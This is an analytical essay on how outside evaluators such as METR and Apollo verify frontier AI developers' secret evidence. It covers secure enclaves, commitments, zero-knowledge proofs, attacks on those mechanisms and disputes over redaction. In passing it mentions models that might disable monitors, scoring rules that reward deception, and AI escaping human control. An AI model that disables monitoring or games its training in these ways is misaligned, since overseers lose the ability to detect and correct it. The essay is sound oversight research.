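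The visitors can ask for paper copies of limited passages that they need for a court filing, an expert's report or the questioning of a witness. They can't print the code just to read it more comfortably. They must keep the pages locked up and record everyone who has inspected the code, and they must not scan the pages. If the owner thinks they have asked for too many pages, a judge can decide.

On-site review would suit the most valuable lines of a capability plan, such as the scoring rule for reinforcement learning. The two people allowed to read the rule could study it in a locked room for an afternoon and leave without a copy.

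An offline room works badly for most other evidence. A large training run can produce millions of transcripts, which evaluators have to search with AI tools, and many of their experiments need hundreds of chips. A developer could keep the recipes in an offline room and provide models and transcripts over a monitored network.

Reviewers who work on someone else's machines can also lose their work. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* were searching OpenAI's training data for their clients' articles on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI had set up for them. After they had spent more than 150 hours on the search, OpenAI's engineers erased their results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the lawyers couldn't use it to trace the articles. The lawyers told the court they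 had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

An embedded evaluator could lose data in the same kind of accident two days before its report is due. A daily encrypted backup held by an outside lawyer would be an inexpensive safeguard. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement usually has to complain to the developer, whereas the newspapers could go to a judge.

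### What employees may tell an evaluator

Files are often hard to interpret on their own. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence in its October assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. The people who ran an experiment may know that a good result came from a broken test. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

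Employees need to know what they are allowed to say, because a disagreement with the company about it can end in dismissal. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

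The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to work with an evaluator can still send it a file that the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. Whoever was right, other researchers who aren't sure what the three did wrong have good reason to say less to the next evaluator.

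OpenAI's November terms are at least clearer. Apollo can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Under a second rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo has its own independent evidence. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in March, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it doesn't have those records, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

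There is a fair reason for this, since engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a developer shouldn't have to answer in public for every rumour. But a request for attestation may reveal who talked. If only four people knew that the monitor was off, their manager can quickly guess which of them it was. The duty to report an approach is worse for a nervous employee, because the company learns of the approach before the employee has said anything useful. The people with the most worrying information may be the least willing to have their names passed on.

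Apollo could protect the engineer by asking for the records of that monitor and several others for the whole first half of the year. The request would look routine, and anyone reading the records could see the gap. OpenAI could protect employees better by letting them approach evaluators without notifying the company, and requiring evaluators to report only trade secrets they hear that fall outside the agreed scope. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is closer to this. Mowshowitz writes that former OpenAI safety researchers found OpenAI's conditions unacceptable.

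A written promise not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions would help at either company, provided it also covered honest mistakes about what was confidential. The developer could still set as severe a punishment as it likes for deliberately passing on a secret.

### Signs that access is failing

A developer can honour an agreement in public while making it useless in practice, and usually no single decision proves this. An evaluator should therefore keep a dated list of its requests, the replies and the reasons given. If the developer refuses to share a file because it would reveal a training method, the evaluator can propose a compromise, such as an edited version or reading the file in a locked room. Without a reason, the evaluator can't tell whether the file contains a valuable method or an embarrassing result. Evaluators who expect a refusal stop asking, so the share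 of requests refused can understate how much the developer is withholding. The list should also include what they would have requested.

The scope of an evaluation tends to shrink through small, plausible changes. For example, the developer may say that the newest model is unavailable for testing this week, or that the engineer who knows the data has moved to another team. At the start, the evaluator can write down what evidence it needs to answer each question. If the developer later withdraws that evidence, the report should list the question as unanswered. Otherwise readers may assume that the evaluator investigated the question and found no problem.

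Fear among the staff is harder to measure, since a quiet employee may just be busy. Evaluators can lower the risk of talking by choosing 30 people from the staff list and interviewing each for the same length of time, so that a manager can't tell who said anything important. If employees who used to stop by the evaluators' desks start asking for a lawyer in the room or answering only in writing, something has probably frightened them. The evaluators should report this to the developer's board without naming anyone, early enough in the pilot to repeat the interviews.

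## Checking claims by computation without revealing the material

Several techniques now let an overseer get an answer about a developer's secret material without seeing it. A computer processes the material, outputs the answer and deletes everything else, whereas a human evaluator can't forget a secret training method after reading it. These techniques suit precise questions, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, much better than open ones, such as whether a plan is wise.

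### How an enclave protects both sides

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data that even the machine's operator can't read. Suppose an overseer has a secret list of documents about dangerous viruses and wants to know whether a developer trained a model on any of them. The developer won't hand over its data, and the overseer doesn't want to circulate the list. They can both load their files into an enclave, where a program compares them and reports only the number of matches.

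*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side can trust the machine. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into every chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that nobody can forge. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

As the enclave loads its software, the chip computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip then signs the hashes in a report called an attestation. Before sending any data, each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report is new, and that the hashes match the software they agreed on. Anyone can rebuild that software from its public source code, so a single honest checker can expose a substitution.

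An attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the agreed software lets an administrator log in, the chip will still produce a valid attestation. The two sides therefore have to read the code, which is awkward when the code is secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while a tool ensures that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Hidden code can still affect the answer, though. A score with ten decimal places could hold several digits of secret data, so the two sides should also agree on how to round it.

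### The Gemini trials

In 2024 the software nonprofit OpenMined tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had much to protect.

Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The research institute AVERI and the benchmarking group MLCommons tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on private prompts from a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The weights and prompts were both loaded into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the evaluators received only overall scores. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under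 5%.

At that price, developers could use enclaves for routine tests. But Flash Lite is a small model, and the largest models need many chips working together. An enclave also protects its users only as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this trial Google owned both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators still had to trust Google not to attack its own machines.

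Such attacks are possible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's description of the H100's protection excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including some that sign attestations. Someone with a signing key can run any program and produce a genuine-looking report that it was the agreed program.

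The attack requires physical access to the server, so an overseer shouldn't rely on an enclave in the developer's building unless someone the overseer trusts guards the server. A neutral company could host the enclave, but then the developer has to trust that company with its secrets.

### The "ironclad NDA"

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose enclaves as an "ironclad NDA" that would resolve Arrow's disclosure paradox. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent shows the investor's agent the whole invention. If the agents agree on a price, the enclave releases the invention and the payment. If they don't, it deletes everything.

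Suppose an invention is worth $100 million with the investor's help and $40 million without it. In the model, an investor who sees the invention outside an enclave can copy it, so the inventor shows nothing and keeps the $40 million. Inside the enclave, the agents split the extra $60 million equally, so the investor pays $70 million. Showing less would lower the price, so the inventor has no reason to hide anything.

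This works only if breaking the enclave costs more than the secret is worth. To make that harder, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several cloud companies, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. Let V be the value of the secret, q the chance that somebody detects the collusion, and C the penalty for each company. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − q) × V/k ≤ q × C, which means V ≤ k × C × q/(1 − q).

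In their rough estimate, three out of five companies would have to collude, the chance of detection is 4.4%, and each company would lose $7.5 billion in future business. The limit is then about $1 billion, so an inventor with a more valuable secret should disclose only a part worth that much.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that large conspiracies are unusually easy to detect. If each company's part instead has a separate 0.5% chance of detection, the limit for three companies falls to about $340 million. With only one company, as in the Gemini trial, the limit is about $38 million. A developer that would lose $500 million from a leak could safely load its whole plan only under the most favourable of these assumptions.

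Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that makes random errors. Half its offers are too low, and the inventor's agent rejects them. A fixed budget limits the loss from offers that are too high. If the inventor is due 60% of an invention's value, the investor can expect to gain as long as the errors stay below 60% of what the best possible invention is worth. Without the budget, the errors must stay below 40%. The model is less reassuring for an overseer, because the worst error would be to approve a dangerous plan, and a budget would not limit that harm.

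### An AI reviewer that forgets

An overseer could still borrow the idea of sending in an AI agent. The agent would read the entire plan, including the scoring rule for reinforcement learning, and return one of a few agreed answers, such as "no concern", "ask about line 4" or "a person should read this". The agent would need no cooling-off period, because the enclave would delete the agent's memory.

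If the AI reviewer were an open-weight model, both sides could check which model the enclave had loaded. But the developer could then test drafts on its own copy until it found wording that the reviewer approved. The overseer could make this harder by giving the reviewer secret instructions, and could measure how often the reviewer misses faults by testing it on old plans whose faults are known. Even a good AI reviewer couldn't ask an engineer why a test result looked odd, so it would be safer to have it decide where people should look than to let it give final approval.

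If the developer also sends an agent to answer the reviewer's questions, that agent may be needlessly secretive. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to discuss an invention with a possible buyer and scored how much the models revealed, from 0 to 1. The enclave and its security check were simulated.

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
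| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model more guarded. A successful check made seven models more open and three less open, so the developer can't assume its agent will share information freely once the enclave is secure. Loading the documents directly would avoid this problem.

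### Publishing a fingerprint of the plan

A developer can also use a hash to prove later that it hasn't rewritten its plan. Suppose that on 1 March a line of the plan reads, "There is a 30% chance of crossing the threshold for automated AI research." The developer adds a long random number, computes the hash of the line and the number together, and publishes the result, which is called a commitment. Nobody can recover the text from it.

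In October, after training the model, the developer gives the overseer the line and the random number. The overseer computes the hash again and checks that it matches the earlier one. If the developer had changed 30% to 10%, the new hash might begin b09d, and the overseer would know the text was different.

Without the random number, a rival who knew the wording could work out the percentage by computing the hash for every whole value from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

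To be able to reveal one line while keeping the others secret, the developer can hash each line separately, then repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair until only one hash is left, which it publishes. To check one line of a ten-line plan, the overseer needs that line, its random number and at most four other hashes, or at most ten if the plan has 1,000 lines.

A dishonest developer could publish commitments to two forecasts, one of 10% and one of 90%, and later reveal whichever looked better. To prevent this, the overseer should keep a register, allow only one current commitment per plan, and require the developer to open every commitment eventually. Plans change for good reasons, so the developer should be able to add dated revisions. The overseer could then see whether a forecast fell the day after someone warned that the original figure would delay the launch.

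Rivals can also infer from a new commitment that the plan has changed. The developer can hide this by publishing a commitment on the first day of every month, whether or not anything is new. These commitments give the overseer a dependable record to compare with the results, but they don't ensure that the original forecast was honest.

### Proving a statement without opening the file

Somebody eventually has to see the text to check a commitment. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a person can prove that she has solved a Sudoku puzzle without showing the solution.

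She starts by swapping the digits at random, perhaps turning every 1 into a 7, and puts each of the 81 digits in a sealed envelope. The checker picks a row, column or box, and she opens its nine envelopes to show nine different digits. Because of the swap, he doesn't learn the real digits. He can instead ask to see the digits that were printed in the puzzle, to check that she swapped them consistently. Then they start again with a new swap.

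There are 28 possible checks, and a cheat must fail at least one. Her chance of passing 500 rounds is about one in 80 million. In software, commitments replace the envelopes and a hash function can choose the checks, so the whole proof fits in one file. The small remaining chance of error is normal. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* describes a classical result that zero-knowledge proofs can't offer the complete certainty of an ordinary mathematical proof.

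The same approach can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. One early system needed 90 hours to prove that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) had produced a single word. A later one took 1 to 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use and infeasible for large models.

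### FlashProve

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A model's provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes as a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. The provider can then prove that those weights produced a given reply, without revealing them.

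Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Most of the costs below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
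| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Computing, compared with normal use | About 70 to 95 times as much GPU time |

The only previous system to prove Maverick's output took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it processes a batch.

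An evaluator could use this to confirm that the public is getting the model it tested. Proving every reply would take far too much computation, but a random sample is enough. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of requests, an evaluator that picked 500 requests at random would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. For a model like Maverick, proving 500 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 78 minutes. The evaluator must choose the requests after the provider has recorded its replies, because a provider that knew which ones would be checked could use the tested model for only those.

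FlashProve can't yet do this for most of the work that worries overseers. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and an AI agent on a long task produces many times that. A checker also normally has to know what calculation a proof is about, even though the weights stay secret. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from METR's embedded team, so it would probably need additional protection for the architecture before using such proofs on them.

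The code could also contain mistakes. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, but Pogorelec notes that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the checked version and the running code all match. An incident in spring 2026 shows why that matters. Google's Quantum AI group had designed an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common form of encryption. According to realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, the group published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuit because attackers might one day use the design.

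Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that it had an even better circuit, although it had no such circuit. Its paper *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company exploited bugs in Google's code. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. An overseer should want outside specialists to attack a proof system before relying on it.

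### Missing inputs and unasked questions

Enclaves and proofs can only check the files they receive. A developer that trains on ten groups of computers could load the records of only nine and get a valid proof that it had stayed below a limit on computation. To notice this, the overseer needs an independent estimate of the total computation. Suppose the developer owns 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 60 days they could perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the records account for only 3 × 10²⁵, the overseer should ask what the chips did the rest of the time.

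The overseer could estimate the number of chips from purchase records, electricity use or a visit. Tools that would verify a data centre's work automatically aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026).

The overseer also has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the item is an elephant. An overseer could likewise receive proof that a training run is small and its data contains no listed virus research, yet miss a scoring rule that rewards lying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that facts about training often can't establish what a model can do or whether it is safe. It suggests using secure hardware to prove that the developer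 ran agreed tests on the model at regular intervals during training.

The table shows how an overseer might divide the work on a capability plan.

| Question | Method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run below 10²⁶ operations? | An enclave adds up the usage records | Whether the records are complete |
| Does the data include any listed virus research? | An enclave compares the data with a secret list | Reworded documents and other datasets |
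| Did the forecast change after the tests? | A commitment | Whether the original forecast was honest |
| Is the released model the one the evaluator tested? | Zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of replies | Whether the tests were hard enough |
| Does the scoring rule encourage deception? | A person reads it on the developer's premises | The reader's judgement, and what the reader remembers |

Answers that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an enclave reports that four developers' latest runs averaged 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and later reports that three of them averaged 4 × 10²⁵. Anyone who sees both answers can subtract the total for the three (12 × 10²⁵) from the total for all four (20 × 10²⁵) and learn that the fourth developer used 8 × 10²⁵.

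The developers and the overseer should therefore agree in advance on a complete list of questions, and the enclave should refuse any others. If several overseers use the same data, they need one shared list, because the answers to their separate questions could together reveal something that no single answer would. The overseer will sometimes need to ask a question that isn't on the list. It should then ask the developer directly, and a person who can see all the earlier answers should check what the new answer would reveal when combined with them.

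## Deciding what the overseer may publish

An evaluator that has read a developer's secrets still has to write something the public can read, and who gives final approval of the text matters a great deal. Evaluators have accepted very different terms, sometimes from the same developer within a few weeks.

### From a full veto to no control

A developer has the most control when the overseer can publish nothing without its approval. METR accepted those terms when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the draft but kept its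 conclusions, including that the risk report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

Even so, a veto makes every published review harder to interpret, because readers never see the ones a developer blocked. If evaluators write ten reviews of a company, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones, readers see seven reviews, of which only two (29%) are critical.

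A developer may instead have the right to redact any non-public information. The evaluator can still publish its conclusions, but the developer can remove nearly all the evidence for them, because an embedded evaluator is there to learn what isn't public.

A narrower right lets the developer redact only fixed categories. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 for METR's six-person team, the company can require narrow redactions but, as 春夏冬 reported, can't veto METR's risk analysis. The scope of this right depends on how the two sides define the categories. Anthropic says it can't publish some information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A category defined as "compute or training information" would cover most of a capability plan.

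A developer can also ask for a delay. OpenAI's embedded evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to publish later. Delay works well for a security hole, because the reason for secrecy ends once somebody fixes it, but badly for evidence about the pace of research. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a three-month delay misses as much progress as a six-month delay used to.

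An evaluator can publish whatever it likes if the developer has no control over its reports, as when METR tested Chinese models that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model would probably respond to this arrangement by showing the evaluator less.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing case so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the free tokens Anthropic provided mostly to analyse data.

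*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys.

METR didn't use the unreleased models, and Brinsa reports that it never requested access to them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, counts the lack of unrestricted access as a limitation, but apparently Anthropic hadn't refused it. For this question, a long series of scores was probably more useful than a few days with one model, although METR had to rely on Anthropic's figures. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased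 models on the same timeline as public ones.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on that question, and the public knows about the check only because METR disclosed it.

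METR did this work under the broad redaction right. It states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic used this power and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Anthropic announced its narrower October terms two weeks before the work ended, but they did not apply to it, so the heavy redactions described below are poor evidence of how those terms will work.

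| What METR estimated | Estimate | Range or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same growth under other ways of analysing the data | | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
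| The same growth when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantial |

The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

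On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, without help from AI, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary of METR's main conclusion, which most but not all of the team shared. But the published benchmark analysis would also fit a much smaller speed-up, and METR settled on a twofold speed-up partly because of evidence that readers can't see.

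### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The comparison below shows what METR published and the kinds of evidence Anthropic removed.

| Question | What METR could publish | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
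| How fast are the models improving? | Benchmark scores and ranges | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | AI for the most part, and not faster growth in compute | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Will it continue? | No obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The last row matters most for policy, because governments have more time if a shortage of chips or ideas is about to slow progress. METR found no such bottleneck, but a reader can't tell whether it ruled out each possible one with data or heard of none in the interviews. A description of the bottlenecks would be highly valuable to readers, but also to a rival, which could use it to decide where to spend its money.

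Redaction can also leave weaker evidence more visible than stronger evidence. The public can read about informal Slack polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The public can also read that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, but can't see some of the evidence that led METR to credit AI instead.

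Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought publishing the details would hurt Anthropic commercially and might help its rivals speed up.

His argument is strong for details about training and bottlenecks, since a faster race would harm the public as well as Anthropic. It is weaker for estimates of overall progress in algorithms. Publishing the share of compute that better methods now save each year would show rivals how well Anthropic is doing but not how to copy it. Rivals might hurry in response, but they could also hurry in response to METR's main conclusion, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

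METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

Relying on the evaluator's judgement would be less of a problem if evaluators had settled methods. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules. Cotra points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could simply verify. Until that changes, other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning and improve on it.

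### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A public report can mislead even when every sentence in it is defensible. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors, and also that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems.

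According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

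Readers who see "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably assume the company is well below the threshold. If the estimate of 1.97 had a two-in-three chance of being within 0.2 of the truth, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 44%. That chance would be smaller if, as Anthropic thought, its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote privately that the figure plausibly did exceed 2 overall, and it could have told the public this without revealing anything about its methods.

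By early November, Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, so she has little more information about this than any careful reader.

Her conclusion depends partly on the baseline. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a twofold acceleration by METR's measure would be only about 1.7-fold by the policy's. Outsiders would need to see more of the internal record to know how the two baselines compare.

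METR could reveal the difference between the public and private wording because it had permission to publish a review of the August report alongside its own assessment. Anthropic had the same broad right to redact that review, so it could have removed the 1.97 figure.

A company can also leave evidence out of its public report from the start, so that it has nothing to redact later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any redactions. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR didn't review whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest. An evaluator should have the right to review such omissions, because otherwise a developer can avoid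 criticism by omitting evidence from the start instead of redacting it.

### The four-company pilot

METR had accepted weaker disclosure terms in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. None of the companies could veto the joint report. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish. After they commented, METR made small edits for accuracy and added some information.

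Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so a company may have removed information without any note. METR admits it lost several interesting details that supported its main claims.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, but a fifth could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing. Nothing suggests that this happened. The possibility still weakens any conclusion about the industry, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave.

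METR openly says that it depends on good relations with the companies, so it offered the silent exit and didn't contest many redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

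An evaluator such as METR could let companies keep the right to withdraw but remove the secrecy by publishing the list of participants on the first day. If a company withdrew, the evaluator would note this in the final report without giving a reason. Some companies might then decline to join, but the published list would at least make their refusal visible.

### The right to describe the gaps

An evaluator that can't publish its evidence can still tell readers what is missing. Apollo Research and Transluce both have the right to do this at OpenAI, and Apollo has publicly complained about its access, which shows that the company hasn't prevented such criticism.

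When an overseer describes information it couldn't see, the description is useful only if it connects that gap to a conclusion. "We did not receive all the requested data" could mean that a spreadsheet was late. A better version would be: "We couldn't see two weeks of monitoring records. If the monitors were off in those weeks, our finding that no model tried to disable them would not hold." Readers can then judge how much to discount the finding without learning how the monitors work.

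METR found that it couldn't easily explain some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing the secret. In such cases, the evaluator can name the broad subject of the redacted evidence and say how much its confidence depends on that evidence. For example, it might say that the redacted evidence moved its estimate from "possibly" to "probably".

### Why a price on secrecy doesn't work by itself

A developer that can redact for free has little reason to redact only its real secrets. An obvious remedy is to charge for each redaction, in the hope that the developer will pay only for those that protect something valuable. Lawyers call such a cost a costly screen. The expense of getting a patent is an example. It deters some inventors from applying, often when the patent would have done the public more harm than good.

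Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, considered using a fee to screen trade secrets and concluded that it would do little good. A screen works only if it deters harmful behaviour more than useful behaviour. But a company values hiding evidence of wrongdoing at least as much as hiding an honest invention, so it will pay the fee for both.

Suppose a developer wants to remove three passages from a report. Hiding a training method is worth $30 million to it, hiding a serious monitoring failure is worth $50 million, and hiding a routine staffing figure is worth $50,000. If each removal carried a fee of $1 million, the developer would publish only the staffing figure. At $40 million, it would also publish the training method, but it would still hide the monitoring failure.

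The paradox in the article's title is that it would be better to charge only for secrets that harm the public, but somebody first has to find out which those are. In one example, a music streaming service keeps its recommendation algorithm secret. The algorithm may be an honest investment that competitors would copy, or it may discriminate against independent artists. A judge or agency can examine it in confidence without ending its trade secret protection, but often lacks the resources to analyse it properly. If the company publishes the algorithm so that others can analyse it, it is no longer a secret.

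An embedded evaluator is better placed than that judge because it has already spent weeks analysing the evidence. It can tell a referee which redactions hide a method and which hide a failure. The developer can then pay only for the redactions that the referee rejects.

Let V be what the developer gains by hiding a passage it has no right to hide, q the chance that the referee rejects the redaction, and F the charge if that happens. Trying to hide the passage doesn't pay if

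(1 − q) × V < q × F, which means F > V × (1 − q)/q.

If the referee catches 80% of improper redactions, the charge would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter the developer from trying to redact the $50 million monitoring failure. With a charge of $15 million, the developer would lose $2 million on average by trying. It would still ask to redact the training method, because it could expect to gain about $28 million even if the referee wrongly rejected 5% of proper redactions.

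The required charge depends heavily on how many improper redactions the referee catches. If the referee caught only 30%, the charge would have to be more than $117 million. No developer would volunteer for that, and expecting one to accept even $15 million seems optimistic. Buccafusco and colleagues likewise treat disclosure bonds and criminal penalties as incomplete solutions. They expect more from limits on secrecy that suit each context, and a short list of permitted redactions is one such limit.

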